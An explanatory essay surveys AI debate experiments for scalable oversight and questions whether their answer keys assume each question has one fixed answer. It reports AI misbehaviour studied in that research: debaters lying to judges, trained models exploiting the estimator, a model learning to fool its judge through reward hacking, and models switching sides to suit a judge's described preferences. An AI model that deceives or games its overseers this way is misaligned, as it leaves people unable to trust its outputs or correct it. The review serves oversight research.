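Nearly every published experiment on debate needs a way to check answers, as a timetable does for questions about trains. The researchers choose questions that have an *answer key*, the labels they count as correct, and report how often the judge's verdict matches it. To tell whether a result applies to a particular request, a reader has to know where the key came from and which questions the researchers threw out.

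### Digits and physics puzzles

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, each with one label. One program argued for the labelled digit and the other for a wrong one. Together they revealed four or six inked pixels. The judge, a neural network given only those pixels, picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest program's win rate if the liar can switch digits | Honest program's win rate if the liar must commit to a digit |
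|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column reports a demanding test, because the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to work. Most of the successful lies claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the rules let the honest program reveal only inked pixels, so it couldn't point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

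The judge learned what digits look like from labelled images before the debates began. Nobody has a similar collection of holidays labelled right and wrong to train a judge on. Each image also has only one label, so if half of all readers took a scrawl for a 4 and half for a 9, only one of those answers would count as correct.

In OpenAI's human debates of 2019, Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Their original target was for judges to be more accurate than people who had read one explanation or none. They raised it because they wanted honesty to have an obvious advantage. At first honesty had no such advantage, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate.

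The team's puzzles had to have "clearly one right answer", be hard for the judge but not for the debaters, need little mathematics and have no knock-down argument. These rules excluded some unambiguous puzzles too. The team had trouble with a question about the odd behaviour of slinkies because none of the debaters could explain it, although videos show what a slinky does. The question has a fixed answer, but the debaters could only have cited the video.

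The researchers also told judges that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and make true claims. This was true because the researchers had chosen the questions and assigned the sides. A judge who heard the same instruction before a debate about Bali and Alaska would look for a liar when there might not be one.

### Stories the judge can't read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. Each question came with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked the genuine quotations. Without that check, the researchers point out, a debater could invent a different story.

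With no help, AI judges chose the right answer 48% of the time, about the same as chance. Debate raised this to 76%, and raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%. *Consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, helped less than debate. With it, AI judges scored 54% and human judges 78%.

The answer key came from people who had read the stories without a time limit. The researchers kept a question only if all of these readers had rated it unambiguous and chosen the correct answer. "Why did the captain turn back?" could pass this filter, but "Was the captain right to turn back?" would fail if even one reader disagreed.

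Khan and colleagues also measured the *win rate*, how often the judge picks a given debater's answer, which doesn't require an answer key. Judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as lone advisers did. Researchers could also measure win rates in debates about holidays, but Khan and colleagues needed the key to tell whether a rising win rate meant that judges were becoming more or less accurate.

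Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. They took 128 questions from each set, and where a question had several options, they kept the correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. Debate beat consultancy throughout. Most judges also did better with a debate than answering alone when they couldn't see the source text. When they could see everything the debaters saw, the results were mixed. On text questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with a debate, while the weakest and strongest judges did better without one.

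When an experiment keeps one right and one wrong option for each question, exactly one debater is defending the truth. This may not hold when a user asks whether to vacation in Alaska or Bali, since both may be good choices or the user may be unable to afford either.

### Rewarding the true answer

Judge accuracy can mislead even when the answer key is correct. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a judge who believes whatever answer an AI model chooses. In the paper's check on school arithmetic problems, one model chose the correct answer over 90% of the time, so this judge would also be over 90% accurate while providing no oversight.

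They propose measuring how much an AI system gains by arguing for the truth. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the system argues for it, and gives the false answer 0.6 when the system argues for that, the *agent score difference* is

log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29.

A positive number means the method favors honesty. In a small trial with 100 arithmetic problems, debate scored higher than every other method, and consultancy did worse than ignoring the AI system. The researchers warn that methods that do well in this trial may work only where the truth is available.

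The formula also requires knowing which answer is true. Suppose a judge gives Bali 0.8 after hearing the case for Bali and Alaska 0.6 after hearing the case for Alaska. The formula still gives 0.29, but now this shows only that Bali is easier to argue for.

### Training the debaters

Most of these experiments prompted existing models to debate. Two studies from 2026 trained models to win debates, which is closer to what the 2018 proposal described.

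Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a small model, with about a billion parameters, to play prover-estimator debate on the same kind of story questions. The answer key for the main questions came from human readers, and the key for the final subclaims came from larger AI models, which voted on whether each was true. Training failed to produce truthful arguments. The models either learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, the side that assigns probabilities to subclaims, or stopped producing informative arguments. Guan and Hou argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but a model this small is a weak test of a protocol meant for systems that outperform people.

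Their trial without training also shows how a measure can mislead. They scored the estimator's probabilities by squared error, so zero was a perfect score. In a few debates, the estimator failed to give a valid probability, yet its error appeared to be zero.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using a far more capable model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class. Alice solved a competition-style mathematics problem, Bob criticised the solution, and a weaker model decided whether Alice's final answer was right. The researchers had reference answers but used them only to measure progress, to imitate tasks that have none.

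When Alice trained without a critic, her reward from the judge kept rising while her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, because she was learning to fool the judge. With a critic, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high. Training directly on the reference answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the two baselines. Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's criticism, because without a limit he wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every time.

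This is some of the best evidence that training by debate can work, and Kenton and colleagues hope to use debate for tasks such as weighing subjective values. But on such a task, a developer would see only the reward. In the run without a critic, the reward rose, which would have looked like progress.

### Code, puzzles and a critic who may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A program counted as correct if it passed a set of test cases, and a puzzle solution if it matched a hidden grid exactly. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution, and another copy could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

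The researchers compared this with letting the proposer defend its solution unopposed. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who accepts every solution scores badly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change from adding a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
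| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. One problem asked for a tree, a branching diagram of n points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. For three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposed program would accept a total of 3. Without the critic, the judge approved the program. After the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge worked through the case and rejected the program. In another debate, the critic correctly said that a program failed when n = 0, but the judge invented a special rule that the program didn't contain and approved the program anyway.

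The companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, explains that the researchers ultimately care about tasks such as research proposals, but didn't start there because they couldn't have told whether the judge was right. They hope a critic can break such tasks into smaller claims that a judge can check. That seems plausible for the parts of a request that have fixed answers, such as whether a passport will arrive before a flight. These experiments give no evidence about how to weigh a late passport against a better beach.

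The post also describes pilot debates in mathematics, in which models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps. The key covered only the final answer, so these solutions counted as correct, even though they would have been useless to a user who asked for an explanation.

### Judges who start out wrong

People can disagree about a question that has a fixed answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The researchers wanted claims with reliable sources, believable false versions and answers that wouldn't soon go out of date. Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate. With a single adviser, it ended at 60.0%, slightly below where it had started. Judges who were sceptical of mainstream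 views on the virus improved about as much with debate as the others did. Whether schools should have closed is more controversial than the claim about masks, but experts can't settle it by checking articles.

The October 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* drew on 507 human judgements about unfamiliar technologies. The researchers wrote the answer key themselves, as 100 pairs of one true and one false statement, and balanced the judges so that about half began with a mistaken view of the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, but did not improve with a single adviser. The best result came from weighted votes by groups of judges, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop may be due to chance.

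The researchers required each debater to stick to a line of argument that fitted its assigned view, because they feared that models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up saying the same thing in different words. This rule is sensible when one statement is known to be false. But if someone asks for advice and two well-informed debaters both conclude that "it depends on your budget", their agreement may be the most useful answer they can give.

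### Debates about subjective questions

In their 2025 study, Carro and colleagues recorded what the debaters themselves believed instead of using an answer key. They began with 300 questions, of which 250 were moral dilemmas or similar scenarios and 50 were contested matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

To find this out, they put every question to four models five times and took the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions. If any of the four models changed its answer, they dropped the question, which left 145. The step makes sense for measuring beliefs, but it removed more than half of the questions, and those are the ones where a fixed answer seems most doubtful. (A model may also change its answer because it misreads the new wording.)

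Before some debates, a model read a description of the judge that was written to conflict with the model's own belief, then chose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution might read that the judge was vindictive. The models often switched to the side such a judge would prefer, but they rarely abandoned their beliefs when they had no description. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and did not play the character described.

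Nobody could calculate accuracy, so Carro and colleagues measured persuasion using win rates and Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results against each other. OpenAI's o3 was the most persuasive debater and won over 70% of the time. All four models had higher ratings when they defended what they believed.

The researchers take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but shared values could also explain it. The four models tended to agree, and consistently chose obeying the law over keeping a promise, for example, when the two conflicted. If the judge had the same values, a debater who argued sincerely would usually be defending the view the judge already favored.

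The judge's consistency fits this explanation. In the debates where both sides spoke at once, every pair of models argued each question both ways and in both orders, which gave 24 verdicts per question. If only the debaters' skill had mattered, each side of a question would have won half the verdicts. Instead, the judge picked the same side 84.5% of the time on average. Carro and colleagues suspect its prior beliefs were responsible. The favoured side may also have been easier to defend, or right. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because the researchers measured the debaters' beliefs but not the judge's.

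Models won more debates when they argued for what they believed, but a second measure gave the opposite result. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing what their author believed, it preferred the ones that models had written against their own beliefs and rated them clearer and more relevant. The questions had no answer key, so the researchers could not check which measure goes with the better answer.

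### Moral, political and creative tasks

Other studies have no answer key and measure agreement, attitudes or variety instead. In many of them, "debate" means a discussion in which AI agents revise their views and no judge picks a winner.

- *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) put 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an online forum to three models. The researchers recorded whom the models blamed, which values they appealed to and whether they reached agreement.
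- In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, an AI rater scored how strongly each statement agreed with a political position, from 1 to 7. A score of 6 describes the speaker's attitude, and neither 6 nor 2 counts as a mistake.
- *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained models to argue about dilemmas, including 156 from novels by Hugo, Austen, Melville and Dostoevsky, and let them reward themselves. Its full title reports that this made them "decisive but pliable". A model can therefore become surer of its moral verdicts and still be easy to talk out of them.

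Creative tasks allow many good answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) scored ideas for both quality and diversity. On one set of tasks, a discussion format designed to preserve variety raised the diversity score from 2.54 to 3.09, or roughly from two and a half distinct ideas to three, while the quality score fell from 75.5 to 74.1. If only one idea per task had been scored as correct, the extra variety would have counted as error.

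Quality scores of this kind come from a rubric, a written list of criteria, and a rubric can hide the same problem as an answer key. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. It relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which political traditions understand differently. An AI judge applying the rubric has to return a number, so it settles on one reading of the term, and the number doesn't show that other readings were possible.

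### Testing the assumption itself

Suppose a researcher collects 100 holiday questions and has a panel of travel agents choose the "right" destination for each. If debate matches the panel 85% of the time, it is good at predicting the panel's choices. If the researcher had instead made the answer key by tossing a coin, debate would match it about half the time, but that wouldn't show that debate is bad at choosing holidays. In both cases, the researcher decided before the first debate that each question had one right answer. Accuracy against an answer key can therefore test whether debate finds a fixed answer, but not whether a question has one.

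None of the experiments above was designed to test the fixed-truth assumption. A study that did so would have to start with real requests and keep the ambiguous ones. It could then proceed as follows:

1. Before any debate, ask the user and about twenty informed people for their answers. Let them reply "several are equally good" or "it depends on something I haven't been told". Ask them all again two weeks later.
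2. Supply whatever details they said were missing, and repeat the questions.
3. Assign each participant at random to one of several debates on the request, all equally well argued, and give the judges the same range of replies.
4. Ask the participants once more, immediately after the debate and some weeks later.

The first two steps estimate how many requests have a stable answer, and how many get one once the user adds a budget or a date. The third step tests whether the answer depends on the debate. If 70% of people want the new job after one debate and 40% after another, the debates are partly creating the preference they are supposed to discover.

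The study would also need questions written to have no answer, such as whether a nonexistent train stops at York, or which destination three friends prefer as a group when their votes form a cycle. The researcher has an answer key for these questions, since the correct reply is always that there is no answer. The share of these debates in which a judge confidently names a winner would be an error rate, which no current experiment reports.

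Agreement would still need careful interpretation, since twenty people can share a mistake. Small groups also produce lopsided votes by chance. If opinion is evenly divided, twenty people will split 12 to 8 or more unevenly about half the time, but 15 to 5 or more unevenly only about 4% of the time. With 200 requests, twenty people each and two rounds of questions, the first step alone would take 8,000 answers. That is expensive but feasible, since Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements for their study of science-fiction stories.
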